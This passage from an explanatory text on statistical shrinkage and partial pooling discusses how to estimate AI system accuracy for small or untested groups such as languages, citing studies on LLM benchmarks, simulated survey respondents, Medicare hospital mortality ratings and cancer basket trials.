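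Some measures are based on even less data than the group sizes suggest. The false negative rate, for instance, depends only on the patients who were readmitted to hospital. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference in this rate between groups, but they concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the classifier treated all groups equally.

Fogliato and colleagues ran a broad early test on language models, using multiple-choice datasets with between 40 and more than 200 groups. Each group was a topic or task, counted separately for each language model. They drew 1,000 samples from each dataset and estimated each group's accuracy directly, by regression, and by combining the two. They then compared these estimates with the group's accuracy on the full dataset. Averaged over datasets and models, the combined estimate had a mean squared error 30% lower than the direct estimate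 and 20% lower than the regression alone.

A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller, so an error of 10 points becomes 8.4. Direct estimation would need about 43% more marked answers in every group to match this. The gain is worth having because the calculation takes almost no work, but it is much smaller than the 75% reduction in the running example.

Borrowing did not help in one of their separate tests on generated text, which used text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. The mean squared errors were 1.0 × 10⁻³ for direct estimation, 19.5 × 10⁻³ for the regression alone and 1.6 × 10⁻³ for the combination, or typical errors of about 3, 14 and 4 percentage points. The predictions were poor and the direct estimates were already precise, so there was little to gain. With errors of these sizes, the formula should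 give the direct estimate about 95% of the weight and not increase the average error. The combination did increase it, so it must have pulled some groups' estimates too far toward the predictions, possibly because the method uses one value of A for all groups, even if the predictions are much worse for some than for others.

The four language models in these tests were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and far better ones have replaced them, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. An accuracy of 95% has about a fifth of the sampling variance of an accuracy of 60%, which leaves less chance error for borrowing to remove. But if a better system performs more evenly across topics, A is smaller too, and the prediction should get more weight.

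### Hierarchical models in current AI evaluation

Since 2025, more evaluators have adopted hierarchical models, which pool results at several levels, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within subjects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released a framework and software package for using these models. One motive is cost, because a task that takes an AI system many steps can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework and states that the models remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

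Their worked examples mainly demonstrate other advantages. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all answers is 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. Partial pooling hardly changes the separate estimates because each subject has over a thousand answers, so the example can't show how much a small group would gain.

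The example does show why the prior needs care. Its prior for the standard deviation between the two subjects has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which implies that they differ very little. Near an accuracy of 75%, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 2 percentage points, which would make the common average count as much as about 530 answers. The samples in the example are large enough to easily outweigh this prior. But a tester who copied it for four languages with 20 answers each would get nearly the same estimate for all four, almost regardless of the answers. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, which would expose the problem.

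Another of their examples uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts at each task. The AI systems usually succeeded at every attempt or failed at every attempt. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information about a system's general ability than one attempt at each of ten tasks, and the statistical model has to give each task its own success rate. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially when AI systems act as agents. If a tester ignores this extra variation, D is too small and the combined estimate relies too heavily on the group's own noisy score.

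In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray tested a hierarchical model that groups similar prompts together, intended for small datasets. On tests of resistance to adversarial attacks, it reduced the average absolute error by 4% to 73% compared with alternatives. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters of results. That stability is useful but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that always equals the overall average is very stable even for groups where it is badly wrong.

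HiBayES was no more accurate than estimates without pooling in a simulation where the true success rate was known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the simulation in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which proposes a related method called HIP-LLM. This method runs a hierarchical model with a range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results. The simulated system had four kinds of task, with between 100 and 1,000 test cases each. Its true overall success rate, weighted by how often users bring each kind of task, was 58.6%. With the correct weights, estimates without pooling were off by 0.8 percentage points, HiBayES by 1.1, and HIP-LLM by 0.4 to 1.2, depending on the prior.

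These differences are tiny compared with the 90% intervals, which were nearly 6 points wide, so the test does not show that pooling is harmful. Pooling also had little opportunity to help, because there were only four groups and the smallest had 100 cases. In addition, the target was an average over the whole system, in which the groups' chance errors partly cancel out even without pooling. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated ten times as many cases, HiBayES and the unpooled estimates agreed to within 0.02 percentage points. The comparison does not show how well either method estimates a single group with 20 cases.

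### What predicts a gain

The gain from borrowing depends most clearly on group size. When Fogliato and colleagues used the same number of questions for every group, they got the following results for the typical dataset, with the mean squared error of direct estimation set to 1.

| Questions per group | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
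| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression alone goes from slightly better than direct estimation to much worse, because its bias remains while the direct estimates improve. The combined estimate keeps a modest advantage throughout. By the formula at the start of this section, the prediction was worth only about 2 extra answers per group in the first row, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. This increase is probably partly because the regression is fitted to the groups' scores, so its predictions also improve when those scores are less noisy. The test with 50 questions left out groups with fewer than 200 questions in the full dataset, so the rows do not cover exactly the same groups.

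Similar groups can gain from borrowing even when their features explain little. Fogliato and colleagues found that, for a given language model, their regression predicted nearly the same accuracy for every topic. Borrowing then works only if the model's accuracy is fairly even across topics. In a separate test, they estimated the quality of image captions in about 40 groups of pictures, and the combined estimates had a mean squared error 80% lower than the direct ones. With image classifiers, the regression alone was very inaccurate when accuracy differed greatly between groups, as with handwritten digits. The combined estimate then stayed close to the direct estimate and was barely more accurate.

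When groups differ a lot, borrowing requires features that explain the differences, as in the 89 opinion items. For AI tests, the results of earlier systems are promising features, but only if those systems have similar strengths to the one being tested, as Kawano and colleagues found with phi-4.

Borrowing also requires enough groups to learn from. Fogliato and colleagues tested classifiers on eight prediction tasks with tabular data, and the regression alone beat the combined estimate on two of them. Both tasks had fewer than ten groups, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest was too few to fit the regression and estimate A well.

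A tester can use a first round of results to estimate the likely gain, with M = p(1 − p)/A. If accuracy averages 60% and a language's accuracy typically differs from its prediction by 20 points, then A is 0.2² = 0.04 and the prediction is worth M = 6 answers. Borrowing would then reduce the mean squared error for a language with 20 answers by about 23%. If the typical gap is 6 points, the prediction is worth about 67 answers and the reduction is 77%. These reductions are averages over all the languages, and borrowing may make the estimate for an unusual language worse.

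## Estimating performance for a group with no data

If nobody has marked any answers in a language, n is zero, so the weight on the language's own data, w = n/(n + M), is also zero. The estimate is then the model prediction, xᵢ′β. In the running example, the regression predicts 75% for the language with 12 correct answers out of 20, so an untested language with the same features would also get 75%. The typical error for the untested language is √A, or 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the language with 20 answers.

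On these figures, having no data makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. But the 6.3 points hold only if the untested language resembles the tested ones, because the tester estimated A from those alone. Languages often go untested because few people write in them online or can mark the answers, and a system may do worse in such languages than their features would lead the tester to expect. With 20 answers, the tester would notice a large error in the prediction, since a score of 2 out of 20 is strong evidence against a prediction of 75%. With no answers, the tester would give the same estimate whether the system worked in that language or failed completely.

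Errors in the coefficients β also matter more without data. For a regression with one feature, fitted to 40 languages with A + D = 0.016 each, these errors add 0.016/40 × (1 + z²) to the mean squared error, where z is the number of standard deviations between the new language's feature and the average. This raises the typical error from 6.3 to 6.6 points for a language at the average, and to 8.9 points for one three standard deviations away, even if the relationship is still linear that far out.

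The features also have to distinguish the untested groups from one another. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models with multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. Measures of a language's digital resources, such as the size of its Wikipedia, predicted accuracy better than geography or language family did. GPT-4o's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a six-level scale of digital resources in a well-documented sample of 100 languages, but only 0.23 across all the languages.

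Part of the drop is probably noise, because many languages had only a handful of questions. But 2,191 of the roughly 2,500 languages on the scale are at its lowest level, so a regression with this feature alone would give all of them the same prediction. This would also be true for models newer than GPT-4o, which is now old.

### Predicting accuracy in a held-out language

Researchers can measure how well such predictions work by treating a tested language as untested. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* with grade-school mathematics problems in 15 languages, from English and Chinese to Icelandic and Marathi. They used 100 problem templates, in which names and numbers can change while the reasoning stays the same. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models and adapted currencies and units. Twenty versions of each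 template in each language gave 30,000 problems. Because the problems match across languages, a difference in scores cannot come from one language having an easier test.

They tested 35 open-weight language models with up to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and fitted a multilevel logistic model to all the answers. Its main features were the language model's size, whether reasoning was on, the number of web pages in the language in the Common Crawl archive, and how much the language's grammar differs from English grammar. It also had group terms for each language, template, language model, and combination of language model and language.

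Model size mattered most, followed by the number of web pages. For a language model of average size without reasoning, having ten times as many pages was associated with an increase of about 0.9 in the log-odds of a correct answer, equivalent to going from 50% to about 71% accuracy. The number of pages mattered less for larger models and for those with reasoning turned on.

To test the predictions, Enevoldsen and colleagues left out one language at a time, refitted the model to the other 14 and predicted every language model's score in the missing one. The predictions were off by 6.0 percentage points on average, which is 39% less than the error from assuming that each language model does as well in the missing language as it does on average in the others. For the average score of all the language models in a language, the error was 3.2 points, 63% less than under the same assumption.

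The difference between 6.0 and 3.2 points comes from what the features can explain. Adding the language features to a model that used only size removed 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance between combinations of language model and language. The features explain well why Marathi is harder than German for most language models, but not why one language model does badly in Estonian when similar ones do not. The unexplained standard deviation was 0.25 in log-odds for languages and 0.58 for the combinations, or about 6 and 14 percentage points near an accuracy of 50%. So about 84% of the remaining variance is specific to one language model in one language.

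The average difficulty of a language is easier to predict for two reasons. The number of web pages is the same for every language model, so it can only explain effects that the models share. Averaging over many models also largely cancels out their individual peculiarities. A health service that will use only one system doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Some estimates were far off. Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, although its size and the features of English implied 75%, and it averaged 58% in the other 14 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 96% in English and 19% in Estonian. The estimates didn't account for each model's own training data. About 90% of the text used to train the Olmo models was English, compared with about 40% for Apertus. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that including such figures for each model would improve the fit. Formatting may also have contributed, because answers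 in the wrong format were marked wrong. The share of answers in the right format ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi.

A small test in the new language can reveal such failures. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when the fit included some templates from the otherwise excluded language.

| Templates from the new language | Error for one language model | Error for the average of all language models |
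| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.98 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.73 | 1.44 |

For one language model, adding scores from ten templates to the prediction reduced the average error from 6.0 to 4.2 points. Scores from ten templates alone have a standard error of about 7.3 points, which corresponds to an average error of a little under 6. The prediction was therefore about as accurate as a test with ten templates, and combining the two was clearly more accurate than using either alone.

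With one or two templates, however, the estimates were worse than with none. A correctly weighted estimate should not get worse on average when it includes more data, so these templates must have had too much weight, probably because the fitted model treated each template as equally hard in every language. In a separate check, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that the difficulty of a template varied between languages even more than the language models' particular strengths did. One template gives 20 answers from each language model, but all of them are to versions of the same problem. If that problem is unusually hard in Estonian, all the language models do badly on it, and the fit attributes this to the language as a whole. Someone with time to prepare ten questions in a new language should therefore write ten different ones instead of ten versions of one.

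The error of 6.0 points applies to languages similar to those tested. All 15 have substantial text online, so the result may not apply to a language such as Wolof. The error also depends on the system. The most accurate system, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning, scored between 90% and 98% in every language, so even a poor prediction could not be far off. The error could also differ for other subjects, because the right answer to an arithmetic problem is the same everywhere, while the right answer to a medical question may depend on local practice.

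### Three ways to add outside information

Testers often have indirect evidence about an untested group, such as a machine-translated test, scores from an older system or marks from an automated judge. This evidence may be biased. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared machine-translated problems in Icelandic with versions corrected by native speakers. The average scores differed by more than one point, the limit they had set for treating the two versions as equivalent. So the tester has to decide how to use evidence that is informative but probably inaccurate.

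Suppose a system averages 80% on properly translated tests in 15 languages and 70% on machine-translated tests in the same languages, because bad translations make some questions unanswerable. A new language has only a machine-translated test, and the system scores 55% on it.

Using that score as a fixed prior means starting from an estimate of 55% for the language and updating it with answers in that language. Since there are none, the estimate stays at 55%.

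A bias correction measures the average error in the evidence for groups whose true performance is known, then adjusts the estimate for the group with no data by that amount. In the 15 languages, the machine-translated scores are 10 points too low on average, so adding 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

The tester can also add the machine-translated score to the regression as a covariate. Suppose that, among the 15 languages, each extra 10 points on the machine-translated test goes with 6 extra points on the proper one. The estimate is then 80 + 0.6 × (55 − 70) = 71%. This is higher than the corrected estimate because the regression accounts for a very low machine-translated score being partly a sign of a bad translation.

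### Kim's test with simulated respondents

Howard Kim compared these methods in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, using a Korean survey of media use. The outside information came from a language model, which received descriptions of about 8,000 invented Koreans, one at a time, and answered the survey questions as each of them. Some companies now sell panels of such simulated respondents as a substitute for groups that are expensive to survey.

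The real survey had 8,675 respondents in 2024, whom Kim divided by sex and seven age bands into 14 cells. Kim estimated the share of each cell that used services such as YouTube and messaging apps, treating the shares in the full survey as the truth. Kim drew 200 random samples at each of five sizes, from 50 to 800 respondents, and applied ten estimators to each sample. To imitate a group with no data, Kim removed one cell from the sample, estimated it from the rest, and repeated this for all 14 cells. Kim registered the estimators and the comparison rules before running the tests, which makes it harder to choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

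Two language models, Gemini and EXAONE, each simulated a set of respondents. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for the missing cells using the smallest and largest real samples.

| Use of the simulated answers | EXAONE, 50 real respondents | EXAONE, 800 | Gemini, 50 | Gemini, 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Bias correction | 9.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
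| Covariate in the multilevel model | 10.3 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| None (multilevel model alone) | 11.1 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The fixed prior did not improve as the real sample grew, which follows from the beta-binomial formula, (X + Mμ)/(n + M). For each cell, Kim set μ to the share of simulated respondents in that cell who used the service. In a missing cell, X and n are both zero, so the estimate is Mμ/M = μ, whatever M is. Answers from the other cells affect M, and therefore how uncertain the estimate appears, but not the estimate itself. With EXAONE's answers, the fixed prior did worse than giving every missing cell the average of the real sample, which was off by 13.7 points with 50 respondents and 12.1 with 800.

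The same thing happens with any other source. When Kim used the previous year's survey as a fixed prior, updating left the estimates for missing cells within 0.003 points of that survey's figures. Those figures were off by only 3.7 points, so the lack of learning did little harm. They came from 9,699 real people, including members of the missing cells. With 50 real respondents in the current year, no estimate based on simulated answers came close to their accuracy. If a new AI test leaves out a language, it is worth looking for results from an earlier version of the same system in that language before simulating any.

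The problem arises because each cell has its own fixed μ. If all cells share a μ that the model estimates from the data, the estimate for a missing cell responds to the other cells, but it can only move towards their overall average. Kim's version of this had an error of 14.2 points with 50 respondents and 12.6 with 800. The multilevel model did much better because it had a separate term for each age band. When Kim removed women in their sixties, for example, the answers of men in their sixties still helped to predict the women's answers.

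To correct the bias, Kim used the real sample to measure how far off the simulated answers were in the observed cells, fitted this bias as a straight-line function of age, and subtracted the fitted value from the simulated answer for the missing cell. With EXAONE's answers and 50 real respondents, this reduced the error from 14.4 to 9.5 points. But the correction is noisy because it comes from a small sample. When Kim applied a correction to the previous year's figures, which had little bias to remove, the error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points with 100 respondents and fell only slightly, to 3.3, with 800. A correction is therefore worthwhile when the bias is larger than the noise in measuring it and the missing group's bias follows the same pattern as everyone else's. A larger sample does not remove bias that departs from a straight line in age, which probably explains why the corrected simulated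 answers were still off by about 8 points with 800 respondents.

For the covariate version, Kim added γ × (sⱼ − s̄) to the multilevel model, where sⱼ is the log-odds of the simulated share in cell j and s̄ is the average over cells. The model estimates γ from the observed cells. If the simulated shares are too high by the same log-odds in every cell, subtracting s̄ removes the error. If they are unrelated to the real shares, γ should be close to zero and the estimates will be nearly the same as without the covariate. Only the pattern across cells matters, which helps explain why Gemini's answers worked better than EXAONE's as a covariate but worse with a bias correction.

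With Gemini's answers and 50 real respondents, the covariate version had an error of 8.3 points, the lowest of any method that used only the current year's data, compared with 11.1 for the multilevel model alone. But Kim built it after seeing the results of the registered comparison, so it needs a test on other data. Kim also achieved part of the gain without simulated answers, cutting the multilevel model's error to 9.9 points by sharing information between neighbouring age bands and letting the difference between the sexes vary with age. Using EXAONE's answers as a covariate did no better than this improved model. With a few hundred respondents or more, simulated answers from either source improved the basic model's accuracy by at most about 1.5 points.

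Even the better methods made some very large errors. With small samples, the multilevel model's estimate for the worst missing cell was off by about 50 points, compared with 42 for the fixed prior. The tests were also easier than many real cases because only one cell was missing at a time. If a survey misses a whole age band, or a benchmark leaves out a whole language family, the cells most similar to a missing one are missing too.

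### Groups that the simulation does not contain

The simulated Koreans included nobody under 19, which Kim had overlooked in the registered plan. The survey's youngest age band runs from 10 to 19, so every simulated member of that band was 19, compared with 15.5% of the real ones. EXAONE's simulated answers for the band differed by 7.5 points from the answers of real 19-year-olds, by 11.8 from those of the whole band and by 12.9 from those of people aged 18 and under. Only 75 real respondents were 19, so the exact figures are uncertain, but their order suggests that the simulation described 19-year-olds fairly well and younger respondents badly.

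Reweighting cannot fix this mismatch, because there are no simulated 12-year-olds to give more weight to. A bias correction is also unreliable, because the other age bands do not have the same mismatch. The mismatch is easy to find in advance by comparing the group's definition with the source's documentation. The same check applies to AI tests. For example, chatbot conversations from adults' accounts cannot show how the system handles questions from children.

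### Simulated groups are too alike

Simulated respondents have a more general fault that matters for small groups. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used two US surveys, one on economic inequality with 1,000 respondents and one on national identity with 1,513. They gave 11 open-weight language models 15 demographic facts about each real respondent and eight of that respondent's answers, then had the models predict the rest. They then examined about 2,500 differences between demographic groups that were at least 5 percentage points in the real data and too large to be chance.

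In the median language model, the simulated differences were about a fifth of their real size. The simulated answers missed 55% of the real differences, and about one in nine of those they did show were in the wrong direction. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think the government should not prioritize reducing economic inequality. Seven of the 11 language models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race.

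The prompts contained enough information for better predictions. Wang and colleagues gave the same inputs to an ordinary logistic regression fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question. It missed only 19% of the differences, and the typical predicted difference was 74% of its real size in the inequality survey and 55% in the other. This regression needs real answers to the question, so it can't be used for a question nobody has asked before. But when only one group is missing, it can be fitted to the other groups' answers.

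The language models also relied heavily on demographic labels. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept each person's earlier answers but replaced their demographic facts with those of another person chosen at random. In the real answers, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the gap between these income groups was 51 points when people were grouped by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their real income. Simulated answers for a group without data may therefore mostly reflect what the language model associates with the group's name.

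These associations were more accurate for people's circumstances than for their opinions. In the inequality survey, the median language model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the 11 language models reversed the direction of this difference. Wang and colleagues left out many comparisons with small groups because the surveys had too few respondents to establish the real difference. They suspect that the flattening is even worse for these groups.

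A covariate can partly correct for flattening. If all the simulated differences were a fifth of the real ones in log-odds, a coefficient of 5 would restore them. But Kim's prior for γ was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so with a small sample the estimate would stay far below 5. If the simulated answers reverse the differences between religious groups but get those between income groups right, no single coefficient can fit both. The gain could well be smaller for opinions, because Kim's questions were about which services people use, and that is closer to circumstances than to attitudes.

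Flattening could mislead AI developers in a similar way. Some testers have a language model play different kinds of users to check whether a system serves them equally well. If the simulated users are more alike than real ones, the system will appear to treat groups more equally than it does.

A check on the overall average would not reveal the problem. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) give an example of two equal-sized groups, where 30% of one and 70% of the other agree with a statement. If the simulation puts both at 50%, the overall figure is right, but the simulation misses the 40-point difference between the groups. Overall figures are often wrong as well. Hou and Wang cite a 2026 Pew Research Center test in which simulated answers to nearly 300 recent survey questions were off by about 12 points on average.

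Generating more answers does not help, because they all share the same bias. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, the true share is 45% and the language model gives the answer 50% of the time. With 100 simulated answers, a 95% Wilson interval contains the true share 81% of the time. With 1,000, it does so only 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. For the same reason, simulated answers should never count towards n in the weight w, so a group with 1,000 simulated answers and no real ones still has an n of zero.

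## Groups for which shrinkage makes the estimate worse

The formula turns a score of 12 out of 20 into an estimate of 71%, because the regression predicts 75% for that language. If the true accuracy is 72%, this estimate is much closer than the raw 60%, but if the true accuracy is 55%, it is much further off. Shrinkage reduces the average error over many groups, but its effect on a single group depends on how far that group's true accuracy is from its prediction.

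### The distance at which shrinkage does harm

Call that distance d. The direct estimate has a chance error with variance D and a weight of w, so chance contributes w²D to the mean squared error. The prediction has a weight of 1 − w and is off by d, which adds a squared bias of (1 − w)²d². The total is

w²D + (1 − w)²d²

The direct estimate alone has a mean squared error of D, so shrinkage does harm when (1 − w)²d² is greater than (1 − w²)D. Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² gives d² > D(1 + w)/(1 − w), and substituting w = A/(A + D) simplifies this to

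d² > 2A + D

The average of d² over all groups is A, which is well below this limit, so shrinkage helps on average. In the running example, A is 0.004 and D is 0.012, so the limit on d is √0.020, or about 14 percentage points. For a language 20 points from its prediction, the typical error is about 15 points with shrinkage and 11 without it.

The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, using the same A and a sampling variance based on 60% accuracy. The third column assumes that the groups' departures from their predictions follow a normal distribution.

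| Questions | Shrinkage does harm beyond | Groups that far from their prediction | Typical error at a distance of 20 points | Typical error of the direct estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24 points | 1 in 5,000 | 18.5 | 21.9 |
| 20 | 14 points | 1 in 40 | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| 60 | 11 points | 1 in 12 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 9 points | 1 in 7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With five questions, the direct estimate is so poor that shrinkage improves it even for a language 20 points from its prediction. With 400 questions, shrinkage makes the estimate worse for more groups, but only slightly. Real groups may include more extreme cases than a normal distribution would produce, for example if an AI system mishandles one script.

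Errors of this size can change decisions. The health service requires 70% accuracy, and with w at 0.25 the combined estimate reaches 70% whenever the system answers at least 11 of the 20 questions correctly. In a language where its true accuracy is 55%, the system passes 59% of the time with shrinkage, but only 13% of the time on its raw score, which requires 14 correct answers. Shrinkage also makes the health service less likely to reject a good system. In a language where true accuracy equals the predicted 75%, the system passes 99% of the time with shrinkage and 79% without.

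### When small groups are also worse

The Fay–Herriot model assumes that a group's departure from its prediction is unrelated to its sample size. This is often doubtful for AI systems. A language with little training text usually also has few test questions, so a system may do worst in the languages with the smallest samples. The formula gives the prediction the most weight in those same languages.

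Suppose a system's accuracy averages 85% across languages, and the tester uses this average as the prediction for every language. One rare language has a true accuracy of 65% and only 20 test cases. The sampling variance is 0.65 × 0.35/20 = 0.0114, so with A at 0.004 the weight w is 0.26. On average the tester will report 0.26 × 65% + 0.74 × 85%, or about 80%, so the reported shortfall is about 5 points when the true one is 20.

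A check on this one language would probably not expose the error. A typical score would be 13 out of 20, and a system with a true accuracy of 80% scores that low or lower about one time in eleven. But ten such languages would together have about 130 right answers out of 200. This combined score of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so an average of 80% for the ten is not credible. Averaging the ten estimates largely cancels their chance errors but leaves the 15-point bias. Including these languages when estimating A would raise A and weaken the shrinkage, but the shrinkage would still pull their estimates toward a figure that is too high.

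### Medicare's Hospital Compare

American statisticians argued for years over this problem in hospital death rates. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published each hospital's 30-day death rate after a heart attack on the Hospital Compare website. Its multilevel logistic model adjusted for how ill the patients were and shrank every hospital's result toward one national average. Some shrinkage was clearly necessary. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a review for Medicare by a committee of statisticians, gives the example of a hospital with two heart attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%.

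But hospitals that treat few patients tend to have higher death rates. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital volume and 30 day mortality*, found this for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in records of about 3.5 million hospital stays. Sharon-Lise Normand had helped develop Medicare's model and later sat on the committee. Both sides therefore knew of the pattern, but they disagreed about whether the model should use it.

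*The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume-Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) compared the model's death rates for heart attacks with the observed rates. The model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals, and adding each hospital's volume (its number of heart attack patients) significantly improved the predictions. The model then shrinks a small hospital's estimated death rate toward the rates of other small hospitals instead of the national average. In Fay–Herriot notation, volume becomes one of the features in xᵢ.

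George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, developed the repair further. Using 377,615 heart attack cases from 4,289 hospitals, they fitted their models to the first two years and tested them on patients from the last six months. No single small hospital had enough patients for a useful test, so they pooled the fifth of hospitals with the lowest volume. Each of these hospitals had treated at most 23 Medicare heart attack patients in three years, but together they had 1,302 in the last six months.

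Patients at these hospitals were older and sicker than average, which by itself would raise the death rate. George and colleagues therefore matched each patient to five similar patients at the highest-volume fifth of hospitals. The table compares the observed death rates with the predictions of Medicare's model and of the simplest repaired model, in which the average hospital effect changes linearly with the logarithm of volume.

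| | Low-volume hospitals | Similar patients at high-volume hospitals | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Model with volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

Medicare's model missed most of the difference. George and colleagues blame a common belief that shrinkage can do no harm, which they say comes from misreading Stein's result. That result does not rule out worse estimates for a set of small hospitals that the model pulls toward the wrong value.

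### Objections to the repair

Ash and colleagues accepted that shrinking toward different values for different kinds of hospital could make sense, and made evaluating this a top priority. They were more cautious about using volume, which they neither endorsed nor rejected. They worried that it would be unfair to pull good small hospitals toward the poor average of small hospitals. They also noted that low volume may be a result of poor quality as well as a cause, if patients and doctors avoid hospitals with bad records. And small hospitals' higher death rates could partly reflect illness that the patient records do not capture, in which case the model would penalize these hospitals for treating sicker people. Ash and colleagues preferred features such as the number of beds, and thought volume from earlier years was probably fine.

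George and colleagues had partial answers. The deaths they studied could not have affected the number of beds in 2008, which was also strongly associated with mortality. Matching made the patients similar in age, earlier illnesses and other recorded characteristics, but George and colleagues acknowledged that it could not correct for anything missing from the records. That limits what the comparison can show about the quality of care, but the predictions of Medicare's model still disagreed with the deaths that occurred.

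The concern about good small hospitals is harder to answer. Medicare's model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. George and colleagues' most detailed model, which also used staffing and whether a hospital could perform heart procedures, rated 906 of them as having high mortality. With so few patients at each hospital, most of the evidence for these ratings must have come from other hospitals. George and colleagues concede that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome the poor results of its peers. They suggest publishing the uncertainty as well, and looking for features that distinguish the better small hospitals.

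The same thing would happen with languages. If the tester in the earlier example shrinks the estimates for rare languages toward 65% instead of 85%, the estimate for the language with a true accuracy of 65% is about right. But if w is still 0.26, another rare language with a true accuracy of 85% gets an estimate of about 70%. Which error matters more depends on how common each kind of language is and how people use the estimate. Users may get wrong medical answers if the estimate is too high, or go without a useful system if it is too low.

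Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association*, compared the usual shrinkage with shrinkage toward hospitals of similar volume, using data on 115,084 patients who had a heart valve replaced. In the quarter of hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, 1.90 times as many patients died as their health would predict. The usual shrinkage gave the median hospital in this quarter a ratio of 1.02, almost exactly average. With shrinkage toward hospitals of similar volume, the medians no longer differed significantly from the observed ratios. One-to-five-star ratings based on the two methods disagreed for 29% of the smallest hospitals but only 8% to 11% of the others. Glance and colleagues concluded that the usual method does not distort the ratings of hospitals with at least 25 cases, Medicare's minimum for publishing a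 result.

That conclusion is more reassuring about the star ratings than about the death rates. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 1.37 times the expected deaths, but the usual method gave the median hospital in that group a ratio of 0.98. A five-star scale is too coarse to show much of that difference.

Hospital volume also predicts mortality better for some conditions than for others. In *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients*, which combines 17 studies, the odds of death were only 10% lower at high-volume hospitals, and the results varied widely between studies. A tester who adds sample size to a regression should therefore estimate its effect from their own data rather than assume that every small group does badly.

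### Small subgroups of patients

Cancer researchers have had a similar debate about basket trials, which test one drug on patients with several types of tumour that share a feature such as a mutation. A trial may include only 20 patients with each type. If the drug acts on the shared mutation, success in one type is some evidence that it will work in another. Borrowing information across types can then reduce the number of patients needed. This matters most for rare cancers, where a large enough separate trial could take many years.

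In 2013, Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn simulated small drug trials with several subgroups to test hierarchical models, which borrow information across subgroups. They found that the models did not work well, because the trial results contained too little information to determine whether borrowing was appropriate. They thought that simply pooling the subgroups could be useful if there was a strong reason to expect the drug to work equally well in all of them.

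With only five subgroups, trial data can barely distinguish a drug that works in every type of tumour from one that largely fails in one type. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in 30% of patients with each of four tumour types but in only 10% of patients with a fifth, and the trial has 20 patients of each type. Estimating A, the variance between the types' true response rates, by subtraction gives zero about one time in five, and all five types then get the same estimated response rate. If the drug works equally well in all five, the estimate of A is still above zero about 40% of the time.

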